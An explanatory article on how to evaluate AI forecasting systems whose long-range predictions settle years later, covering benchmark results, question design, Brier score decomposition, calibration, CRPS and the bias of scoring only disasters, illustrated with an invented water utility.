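# Judging AI predictions and plans whose outcomes arrive years after the decision

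## A decision now, an outcome years later

A long-range forecast is a statement made today about whether something will happen years from now. Public bodies and companies depend on such forecasts because reservoirs, power stations and pension funds take years to set up and then last for decades. People who need these forecasts increasingly ask an AI system, partly because of cost. The system is usually a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) with search tools. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster will take the question right away. But anyone who acts on a ten-year forecast has to do so long before the outcome is known.

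Suppose a water utility has to decide this year whether to build a new reservoir, build a desalination plant, or only repair its leaking pipes. Its managers ask an AI system whether the region will run short of water within ten years and what to build. Shortages occurred in 20% of comparable regions over a similar period. The AI system estimates a 30% chance for this region and recommends the reservoir. What would justify relying on that 30% estimate today?

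The 30% is a *probability forecast*, which gives the chance of an event as a number rather than a yes or no. The ten years between the forecast and the date it concerns are its *lead time*, which some writers call the horizon. The 20% is the *base rate*, or how often such events have happened in comparable cases, and anyone with the records could have worked it out without AI. A question *settles* when its outcome becomes known. For the invented utility, a shortage in year three would settle the question at once, but a "no" would take the full ten years.

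A forecast is *diffuse* when it lies close to the base rate or, for a quantity such as annual rainfall, when it spreads over a wide range of values. The invented utility's 30% is fairly diffuse, though it still makes ten years without a shortage more than twice as likely as a shortage. A forecast can be diffuse because the system knows little about the region or because nobody could know more that far ahead, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

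The managers could be judging the single forecast of 30% for this region, the forecasting system or the plan to build the reservoir. The system is everything that produced the forecast, including the model, the search tools, the wording of the prompt and any averaging over repeated runs. A very good system can still give a poor forecast for a region with bad records. The plan can be bad even when the 30% is accurate, for instance if the reservoir would take twelve years to fill. And if the reservoir would pay for itself at a 10% chance of shortage as well as at 40%, the plan may be fine even though the forecast is off.

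### What one outcome can show

Suppose the region in the invented example does run short of water in year eight. Neither that shortage nor ten years of full reservoirs would show whether the 30% forecast was right, because a 30% chance allows for both. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

One outcome shifts the odds only slightly between the AI's forecast of a 30% chance of a shortage and the base rate of 20%. A shortage is 1.5 times as likely at a true chance of 30% as at 20% (0.30 divided by 0.20). Ten years without a shortage are about 1.14 times as likely at a true chance of 20% as at 30% (0.80 divided by 0.70). A manager who started out evenly split between the two figures would therefore lean 60 to 40 towards the AI's figure after a shortage, and 53 to 47 towards the base rate after ten years without one.

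When a forecast is more extreme, a single outcome is stronger evidence about the forecaster, though still weaker than people tend to think. One of the misses Alexander lists for top human and AI forecasters is a 5% chance, given in summer 2026, that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of mathematical prize problems) that year. If 5% was the right probability, a miss like this would still happen one time in twenty. Alexander's case against these forecasters rests on more than that miss, because they have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Some experts in the field still don't agree that there is a problem.

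Several outcomes are better evidence than one, so it is natural to judge the system over many forecasts instead of judging a single forecast. If the AI system gave many regions a 30% chance of drought, it would take about 110 of them to tell a true rate of 30% from a true rate of 20%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That number assumes the regions are independent. Droughts cross boundaries, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar outcomes, each adds less evidence, and more than 110 would be needed.

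Waiting for outcomes also takes longer than AI systems stay in use. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public test in which AI models and people forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Some questions call for forecasts at eight lead times, the longest of them ten years. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the first models tested, in the summer of 2024, so their ten-year forecasts will settle in the summer of 2034, when nobody will be choosing between those two models. By October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*), but it had lost first place by the following summer.

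Newer systems generally score better than older ones at short lead times, which supports the argument that an old record at least gives a floor for a newer system's performance. ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. Bastani and colleagues give GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, a score of 0.101. Nobody has been able to measure whether forecasts at ten years improve along with forecasts at one month.

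### Where AI forecasting stands at short lead times

Most of the evidence about AI forecasters comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months. The best AI systems now predict those outcomes about as well as the best human forecasters.

Half of ForecastBench's score comes from questions that software generates from regularly updated data, such as stock prices, inflation rates and counts of riots. The other half comes from "market questions", which the researchers take from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters, people who did consistently well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the original 2024 test, the superforecasters clearly beat the best model (p < 0.001), and the models did only about as well as the median member of the public. By October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower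 is better. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that the best model would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The result came a little early. The Forecasting Research Institute published it on 16 July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, runs several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. A test of whether this system and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave p = 0.41, meaning that if they were, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these tests found a statistically significant difference,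 which is weaker than showing that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. A larger caveat, which the Institute raised itself, is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical method for linking those predictions to the present grows less reliable with time.

That caveat is the main target of Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, which appeared eight days later. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer. The company objects that AI systems which improve every month are being compared with a single snapshot of human performance. It adds that the people in the snapshot worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. Those people and the current systems also answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relies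 on estimates of how hard each question was. Bastani and colleagues had already described the comparison for GPT-4.5 as fully extrapolated.

Good Judgment is right that this weakens the claim of parity, but the objection gives no reason to think that the AI systems are behind. Testing that requires people and machines to answer the same questions in the same weeks, and the forecasting platform Metaculus has been running that comparison since 2024. Its tournaments compare AI "bots" from outside developers with a team of ten professional forecasters. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that no bot can copy them. The table gives the bot team's average score in each season, where zero would mean a draw and a negative number means that the professionals did better.

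| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals won the season by 0.26 points a question, which is tiny next to the variation between questions (p = 0.935), so their win is no real evidence that they are better. Good Judgment's article cites Metaculus for the claim that professionals lead by a large margin in every season, which was a fair description up to the middle of 2025 but doesn't fit either season of 2026. Individual professionals still do well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

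Informed opinion has changed along with the scores. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks they are close. Alexander goes further, saying that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions.

These results don't apply to every AI system. The near-draw in the summer came from a team of the ten best bots, and when Wilson pooled all 274 bots, the score fell to −12.08. Metaculus also entered its own bots in the spring season. They ran well-known models with a news search and one standard prompt, and none made the top ten. Alexander puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. The managers of the invented utility should therefore find out which kind of system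 they are using before they judge it by leaderboard scores.

Forecasters answering market questions on ForecastBench's main board see the market price, which is the market's own estimate, and some models just repeat it. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed more than 400,000 settled forecasts to test what entrants add to the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. On an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50, plain models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

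This matters for long-range questions. Nobody is trading on whether the invented utility's region will run short of water, so an AI system can't improve its forecast by reading a crowd's estimate. The leaderboards don't report how much of the top systems' scores comes from reading such estimates.

Metaculus opened its spring season on 7 January 2026 and asked only questions that would settle by the end of May. Typical ones concerned Tesla's first-quarter deliveries and whether OpenAI would file for a stock listing before 15 March. Metaculus runs three such seasons a year, so its questions have to settle within months. ForecastBench includes longer lead times, with data questions that settle after 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days and then after three, five and ten years. But a system joins the main board 50 days after it first submits. Cassi's leading entry carries the date 10 May 2026 in its name,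 so by the July announcement only its 7-day and 30-day data questions can have settled. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly noted in April that the settled questions lean towards the shortest lead times. No system's three-year data questions can settle before July 2027.

It is hard to say how much of this skill would carry over to ten-year questions. Looking up base rates, gathering data and keeping one's probabilities consistent help over any period, but other parts of the skill look specific to the short term. For example, the standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time. This is excellent advice for a question about next month, but much less useful over ten years, when a region's population, climate and farming can all change. Many of the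 short questions are also nearly decided when the forecaster first sees them. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, whereas the outcome of a ten-year shortage question with a base rate of 20% is much less certain at the start.

### Why old forecasts do not fill the gap

Many ten- and twenty-year forecasts have come due, but we can learn very little from them about how far ahead people can predict. This was the main finding of Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation that funds work with distant, uncertain outcomes, so it had a practical interest in the answer. Muehlhauser searched for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts, then commissioned a new one with a target of at least 400 forecasts.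 A clearer record of human forecasting would also give us a baseline for judging whether AI can predict further ahead.

Vagueness is the most basic problem. Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But we can't judge a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 without deciding how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" some time between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters run into this problem more often at long range because they are describing technologies and measurements that don't properly exist yet.

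Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if the data go missing. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15. Over decades, agencies often stop collecting a data series or change its definitions.

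We can't tell whether most of the old forecasters had the right level of confidence, because they gave no probabilities or used words like "likely", which different readers take to mean very different things. Suppose half of a forecaster's predictions came true. That is a fine result if the forecaster was 50% sure of each, but a terrible one if the forecaster was 90% sure.

A high success rate means little without a baseline. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster can be right nearly every time by making only easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Someone who gives each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will look well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances match how often things happen. The remedy is to compare the forecasts with those from a naive method, such as extending the trend in a straight line or polling educated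 people, applied to the same questions at the same time. Hardly any of the old forecasting exercises left the material needed for this comparison. Many were also run without a plan to check the results, so it is unclear how hard the forecasters were trying to be accurate.

Making the forecasts checkable afterwards was also difficult. The commissioned study treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first occur in about a certain year. This made "approximately correct" easy to define, but it produced odd verdicts on forecasts that had meant something else. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

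The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults. His forecasters gave probabilities on precisely worded questions with a fixed list of possible answers, so he could compare their forecasts with random guessing. In his later and better-known project, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Those in the earlier one, *Expert Political Judgment*, looked up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005. More have come due since, and they are the best available evidence on how accurate people are over longer periods. However, they concern elections, growth rates and defence budgets, and human experts made them a generation ago. Muehlhauser was unsure how far such results applied even to Open Philanthropy's own staff.

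The hypothetical utility is better placed than most of these old forecasters because its AI system gave a probability and the 20% from comparable regions provides a baseline. But it could still make their other mistakes. Its managers haven't decided whether "running short" means a ban on watering gardens or dry taps, and nobody has made sure that someone will still be measuring the chosen outcome in ten years.

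## Recording forecasts and scoring them when outcomes arrive

The managers of the invented utility can't score their 30% forecast until they decide what counts as running short of water. Deciding today takes almost no effort. If they waited ten years, they would argue about the definition, because everyone would know which one makes the forecast look good.

A scorable question might read: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, local time, will the utility ban household hosepipes for at least 30 days in a row, according to the regulator's yearly register of restrictions?" The base rate has to use the same definition, so the 20% from comparable regions can't serve as the baseline for this question if it counted dry taps instead of hosepipe bans.

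*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, gives detailed rules for wording such questions. AI agents were told to define every important term and to give a start date, an end date and a time zone. If a term is hard to define, the agent should use a measurable stand-in, such as more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours in place of "war". The question must also name a source that will certainly exist when the question is resolved (settled), such as a statistic an agency publishes every month rather than a report a consultancy might not write.

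Bosse and colleagues wrote these rules for questions that would settle within three months. Over ten years the regulator may drop its register or redefine a ban, so the utility should also name a second source, a person to rule on unclear cases, and the circumstances that would void the question. The agents also had to adjust numerical thresholds until the outcome was as uncertain as possible, which makes for a good test of forecasters but doesn't suit a real decision. The utility should instead choose the threshold at which it would act differently, even if the answer is then probably "no".

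The record should include the forecast as a number, or as a set of *quantiles* if it concerns an amount. A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. The record should also include the baseline and how it was calculated. A base rate calculated later, from the same outcomes being scored, uses information that no forecaster had.

An AI forecaster is harder to identify than a person. Bosse and colleagues list each model's exact identifier, reasoning setting and temperature, which controls how much its answers vary from run to run. They also separated research from forecasting. In October 2025 an agent gathered and saved evidence from the web on each question, and a model then turned that evidence into a probability. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro late that year, the researchers could still run it on the October evidence. A utility that keeps the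 prompt, retrieved documents and answer from every run could also test later models on old evidence, although a later model may have learned in training what happened in the meantime.

### Writing and settling questions in bulk

The utility needs outcomes from many questions to judge the system. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Writing and settling such questions by hand is slow, so Bosse and colleagues automated the work.

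The questions came from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles along with some forecasts of company revenue. An agent with web search proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, 14,073 in all, and another agent made them precise. Other agents then rated each question on whether it was worth forecasting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept, and removing duplicates left 1,499, roughly one in nine of the proposed questions.

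In January 2026 three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. The system recorded 436 questions as "yes", 1,058 as "no" and 5 as void. An expert then settled 100 of the questions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been void. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this check that the system makes errors on about 5% of questions (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that about 4% of the questions need to be voided. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has voided about 8%. The 4% may be slightly too low, since outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

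Agents had most trouble confirming that something obscure had *not* happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong, because finding no news of an event doesn't mean that it didn't happen. Most questions about rare disasters end in this kind of "no", so for the invented utility, a register that shows zero bans is much better evidence than a news search that finds none. Another question concerned grants that a government website would list by a certain date. Gemini looked at the page as it stood in January, while Opus sometimes went to archived copies from the right period. The utility could save a copy of the register every year so that the people who later score its forecasts don't have to search for old versions.

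Data sources can also fail within months. One of the 100 hand-checked questions was void because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. That is only one case, but it arose within a single quarter, and the utility's question has to remain resolvable for forty quarters.

Recording the wrong outcome hurts confident forecasters' scores the most. A 95% forecast of an event that happened adds 0.0025 to the Brier total. If someone records that the event didn't happen, the forecast adds 0.9025, as much as 361 correctly scored forecasts like it.

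### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Once the outcomes are known, the simplest way to score the forecasts is to average their Brier scores. But that average combines two abilities, only one of which is easy to improve. Suppose 100 regions have reached the end of a ten-year forecast period and 20 had shortages. Forecaster A gave every region a 20% chance. Forecaster B gave 10% to half the regions and 30% to the other half. Forecaster C gave 5% to 80 regions and 80% to the other 20.

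To take the score apart, collect all the regions to which a forecaster gave the same probability $p$, and call the share of them that had a shortage $f$. Each shortage costs $(1-p)^2$ and each region without one costs $p^2$, so the average cost in the group is

$$f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2 = (p-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The term $(p-f)^2$ is the squared gap between what the forecaster stated and what happened. The term $f(1-f)$ would remain even if the forecaster had stated $f$ exactly, because it is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Now write $\bar{o}$ for the base rate across all regions. The total variance of the outcomes, $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, always equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them. The average of $f(1-f)$ is therefore $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ minus the average of $(f-\bar{o})^2$. Averaging over the groups, with each group weighted by its number of regions,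 gives

$$\text{Brier} = \text{average of }(p-f)^2 \;-\; \text{average of }(f-\bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits the Brier score into *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separated risky regions from safe ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is the same for every forecaster.

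| Forecaster | Forecasts, with shortages in brackets | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for 100 regions (20) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 10% for 50 (5), 30% for 50 (15) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| C | 5% for 80 (12), 80% for 20 (8) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The uncertainty term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three, which is also A's whole score. B is calibrated too, and its score is 0.01 better than A's because it distinguishes two kinds of region. For C, shortages occurred in 15% of the regions forecast at 5% and 40% of those forecast at 80%. Its reliability term is 0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.04, four fifths of which comes from the twenty "80%" forecasts. Its resolution is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.01, the same as B's.

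C sorts the regions as well as B does but scores worse than A, who did no work on any individual region. B scores about 6% better than the base-rate forecast and C about 19% worse, though what either is worth in money depends on the decision. Even occasional exaggeration can make a forecaster score worse than the base rate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs a forecaster who does so despite giving exactly the right probability five times out of six. The sixth time, the forecaster says 100% when the true chance is 55%.

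Reading "5%" as 15% and "80%" as 40% corrects C's fault, and the recalibrated forecasts score 0.15, level with B. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that Murphy's reliability term can be defined as what a forecaster would gain from recalibration, and his resolution term as how far the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate. No such correction can help A because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, a statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but can't improve resolution.

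Forecasters like C exist in practice. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) examined one-day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, during the 2016 rainy season, using a split similar to Murphy's. Forecasts from the European weather centre's world-leading system separated wet days from dry ones better than a seasonal average did (0.044 against 0.032). But their miscalibration was so large (0.066) that they scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for stating the overall frequency of rain every day. A statistically corrected version scored 0.232, because the correction cut the miscalibration to 0.018, though it also lost some of the separation.

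That correction was possible because the outcome of a one-day forecast is known the next day. The invented utility would have to wait ten years to learn that C's 80% forecasts come true only 40% of the time, and even then the 40% would be a rough estimate, with a standard error of 11 percentage points because it is based on only 20 regions. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the related point that the split, when calculated from a sample, overestimates how well the forecasts would score after recalibration.

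On questions that settle within three months, AI forecasters look more like B than like C. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, with a resolution of 0.085 and a reliability term of 0.013. But all five combinations of models they tested overestimated the chance of "yes". Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the questions ended in "yes". This bias is easy to correct with hundreds of settled questions.

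### Sharpness, and why calibration comes first

Before any outcomes arrived, C would have looked the most impressive of the three, because forecasts of 5% and 80% seem more informative than forecasts of 10% and 30%. This quality is called *sharpness*, and it depends only on how concentrated the forecasts are, not on the outcomes. A probability is sharper the closer it is to 0% or 100%, and a forecast of an amount is sharper the narrower its range. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as possible *subject to calibration*.

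The figures for A, B and C show why the condition matters. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals their resolution, so spreading the probabilities further apart does mean sorting the cases better. B is calibrated, and both figures are 0.01. C's forecasts have a variance of 0.09, nine times their resolution. If C's stated probabilities had been correct, C's expected Brier score would have been 0.07, but the actual score was 0.19.

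Gneiting and colleagues also showed that a calibration test can reveal little without a check of sharpness, meaning how narrow the forecast ranges are. In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, they drew a number to represent the current state of the world, then drew an outcome from a bell curve centered on it. One forecaster knew the current state. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, knew only the long-run distribution and issued the same forecast every time. Both passed the usual test, which checks whether outcomes land equally often in every tenth of the forecast distribution, as they should for a calibrated forecaster. But the informed forecaster's 90% ranges were about 3.3 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's were about 4.7.

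One forecaster's predictions were too high, too low or too vague in every round, yet they passed the calibration test almost perfectly because the errors cancelled out. An AI system that exaggerates droughts in wet regions and understates them in dry ones could likewise look calibrated overall. Checking wet and dry regions separately could reveal these errors, provided that each group contains enough forecasts.

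Unlike calibration, sharpness can be measured on the day of the forecast. If the utility's AI system gave every region in the country a figure between 28% and 32%, its managers would know that the forecasts weren't sharp. They still couldn't conclude that the system was unable to tell safe regions from dangerous ones, because a badly underconfident system might give the safe ones 29% and the dangerous ones 31%.

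### Scoring forecasts of an amount

The utility may care less about whether there will be a shortage than about how long it will last. The usual score for a forecast of an amount is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. It turns the forecast into a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold ("will the outcome be at most this much?"), takes the squared error for each and adds them up:

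$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, $y$ is the actual outcome, and the bold 1 equals one when $y$ is at most $z$ and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the outcome.

Suppose a region in the invented example can have no restrictions, two months of restrictions or twelve. Forecasters D and E both put the chance of no restrictions at 80%. D gives 18% to two months and 2% to twelve, while E gives 10% to each. Their Brier scores will be identical on the question of whether there will be any restrictions.

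| Months of restrictions | D's CRPS | E's CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.084 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 1.284 | 1.380 |
| 12 | 10.884 | 9.380 |

If the twelve-month shortage happens, thresholds between zero and two months add 0.80² × 2 = 1.28 to both forecasters' penalties. Between two and twelve months, D is 98% sure that the outcome lies below the threshold, which adds 0.98² × 10 = 9.604. E is only 90% sure, which adds 8.1. D's penalty is 0.096 lower than E's in every region that avoids the long shortage, but 1.504 higher in every region that has one. E therefore scores better overall if more than 6% of regions have the long shortage, so among a hundred regions a handful of extreme cases would decide the result.

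D and E have the same 50%, 80% and 90% quantiles, but the 95% quantile is two months for D and twelve for E. If the managers save nothing above the 90% quantile, nobody will be able to tell which forecaster was right about the event that matters most. The managers should also keep the yes-or-no forecasts, since CRPS and the Brier score can rank the same AI models in opposite order.

### How calibration figures mislead

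Many evaluations of AI models report calibration as a separate number, often the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and average the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A and B both score zero, the best possible result. If the utility chose its forecaster by this number alone, it would have no reason to prefer B to A, and A's method requires no AI.

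Real rankings change in the same way. Bosse and colleagues found GPT-5 Mini slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, with a reliability term of 0.015 against 0.018, but GPT-5 had the better Brier score because it better separated questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares four AI models with market odds, mostly on sport, shows a larger gap that calibration and sharpness alone would not reveal. As a group, the models were as well calibrated as the market and spread their forecasts just as widely, but their resolution was only about half the market's, mainly because they lacked relevant information.

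Small samples cause the opposite mistake, making calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated. If ten regions each have a true 20% chance of a shortage, and a forecaster says 20% for all of them, exactly two shortages will occur only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, the observed frequency differs from 20% and the reliability term is above zero. Across all cases, the term averages 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016, which is entirely noise and is larger than B's whole advantage over A.

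More data helps only if the number of bins doesn't grow with it. A hundred such forecasts still give an expected reliability term of 0.016 in ten bins of ten, but 0.0016 in a single bin. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the standard calculation overestimates the reliability term and that no version of the decomposition can be free of bias. They proposed a correction that reduces the bias. In Siegert's simulations of 250 forecasts at a time, the standard calculation overestimated the reliability term by an average of 0.0032, while the corrected one underestimated it by 0.0012.

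The expected calibration error has the same problem. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that it is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because noise in the observed frequencies adds to the gaps between them and the model's stated confidence. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) reports it for four models on 25 questions in each of six subject areas. If each set of questions fell evenly into five bins, a perfectly calibrated model that was about 80% confident throughout would show an error of about 0.13 by chance alone. On geopolitics, GPT-5's error was 0.09 and Claude 3.7's was 0.12, so we can't tell which is better calibrated or whether either is miscalibrated. GPT-4.1's error of 0.45 is much too large to be due to chance.

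Scores can be quite noisy even with 500 questions. Bosse and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro forecast better when an agent first broke each question into smaller ones. On a random 500 of their questions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. All of the gain came from the reliability term, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while resolution dropped slightly. But Gemini without the agent had a reliability term of only 0.013 on the full set, so it seems to have scored worse on the 500 questions by chance, and part of the gain may be due to chance too.

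The choice of bins also affects how well calibrated forecasts look, so a researcher who wanted a flattering chart could try several numbers of bins. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that papers rarely justify their choice. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted stated against observed frequencies for the corrected rain forecasts from Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different charts.

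Their remedy, CORP, lets the data choose the bins. It assumes only that a higher forecast should never go with a lower chance of the event. CORP sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and lists their outcomes, say 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next, it merges the two into a bin and replaces them with the average of all the outcomes in that bin, repeating until the values never fall. Here the 1 and the two zeros after it merge, which gives 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. Statisticians call this *isotonic regression*. The resulting values are the recalibrated forecasts, and the difference between the scores before and after recalibration measures the miscalibration. For A, B and C the result is the same as Murphy's, because their observed frequencies already rise with their forecasts.

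CORP removes the arbitrary choice, but with only six outcomes the pooled values are still noisy, and they fit those outcomes more closely than they would fit new ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add a band to the chart showing how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's results would stray by chance over the same number of forecasts. The band assumes independent cases, so it would be too narrow for neighbouring regions in the same drought.

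### Scoring only the disasters

People tend to look up old forecasts after something has gone wrong. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though a higher court later acquitted them. After the financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use both cases to introduce a statistical problem. If we judge forecasters only when disaster strikes, their best strategy is to always predict disaster.

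If we score A, B and C on only the 20 of 100 regions that had shortages, A gets 0.64, B gets 0.57 and C gets 0.5575. C, the worst of the three on the full record, now has the best score. A forecaster who said 100% for every region would get a perfect score of zero.

Lerch and colleagues simulated a larger version. One forecaster had all the information anyone could have had, and another took the same forecasts and added a large constant to each. Over all 10,000 cases, the informed forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the exaggerator 2.05 (lower is better). On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the exaggerator scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The reversal disappeared when the outcomes were highly predictable, so it is a danger when even the best forecaster knows little, as is usual ten years ahead.

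*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect this treatment have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will check their false alarms. The invented utility should therefore keep scoring forecasts for regions where nothing happened. Grouping cases by outcome creates the bias, but managers may still group them by forecast, for example by looking at every region with a forecast above 50%.

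If the utility cares mainly about long shortages, it can still emphasize them by using the *threshold-weighted* CRPS, which scores every case but gives some thresholds more weight than others. For D and E, that could mean counting only the part between two and twelve months, in every region. When Lerch and colleagues scored their two forecasters this way, the informed one again won easily, by 0.018 to 0.575. However, weighting didn't generally make it easier to detect which of two forecasters was better, so the utility can use it to reflect its priorities but not to make up for having too few cases.

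### The choice of baseline

A good score may only mean that the baseline was weak. In Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench, copying the market price that entrants saw would earn a Brier score of about 0.084. Answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. The copier looks excellent compared with that baseline but has no skill compared with the market price.

The date of the market price used for comparison also matters. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and by the due date the market's score has improved to about 0.077. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the older price, and 239 did no better than copying the newer one. The older price is the fairer test of what an entrant added, because the newer one did not yet exist for entrants to copy.

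A forecaster's margin over the baseline stays comparable for longer than a score does. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had increased. Their margin over the market's Brier score stayed at 0.0173.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), another benchmark for AI forecasters, divides the margin over the base-rate forecast, like the score, into a gain in resolution and a difference in reliability. B beats the base-rate forecast by 0.01, all from resolution. C gains the same 0.01 from resolution but loses 0.04 from poor reliability, for a total of −0.03. A utility that saw only this total might dismiss a forecaster that recalibration could make useful.

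The forecaster and the baseline should answer the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) takes the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question and averages those differences, so that a forecaster isn't penalized for getting more of the hard questions. For B and A, this method gives an average difference of 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.008, so 100 regions are too few to show that B is better than the base rate. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 470 independent regions.

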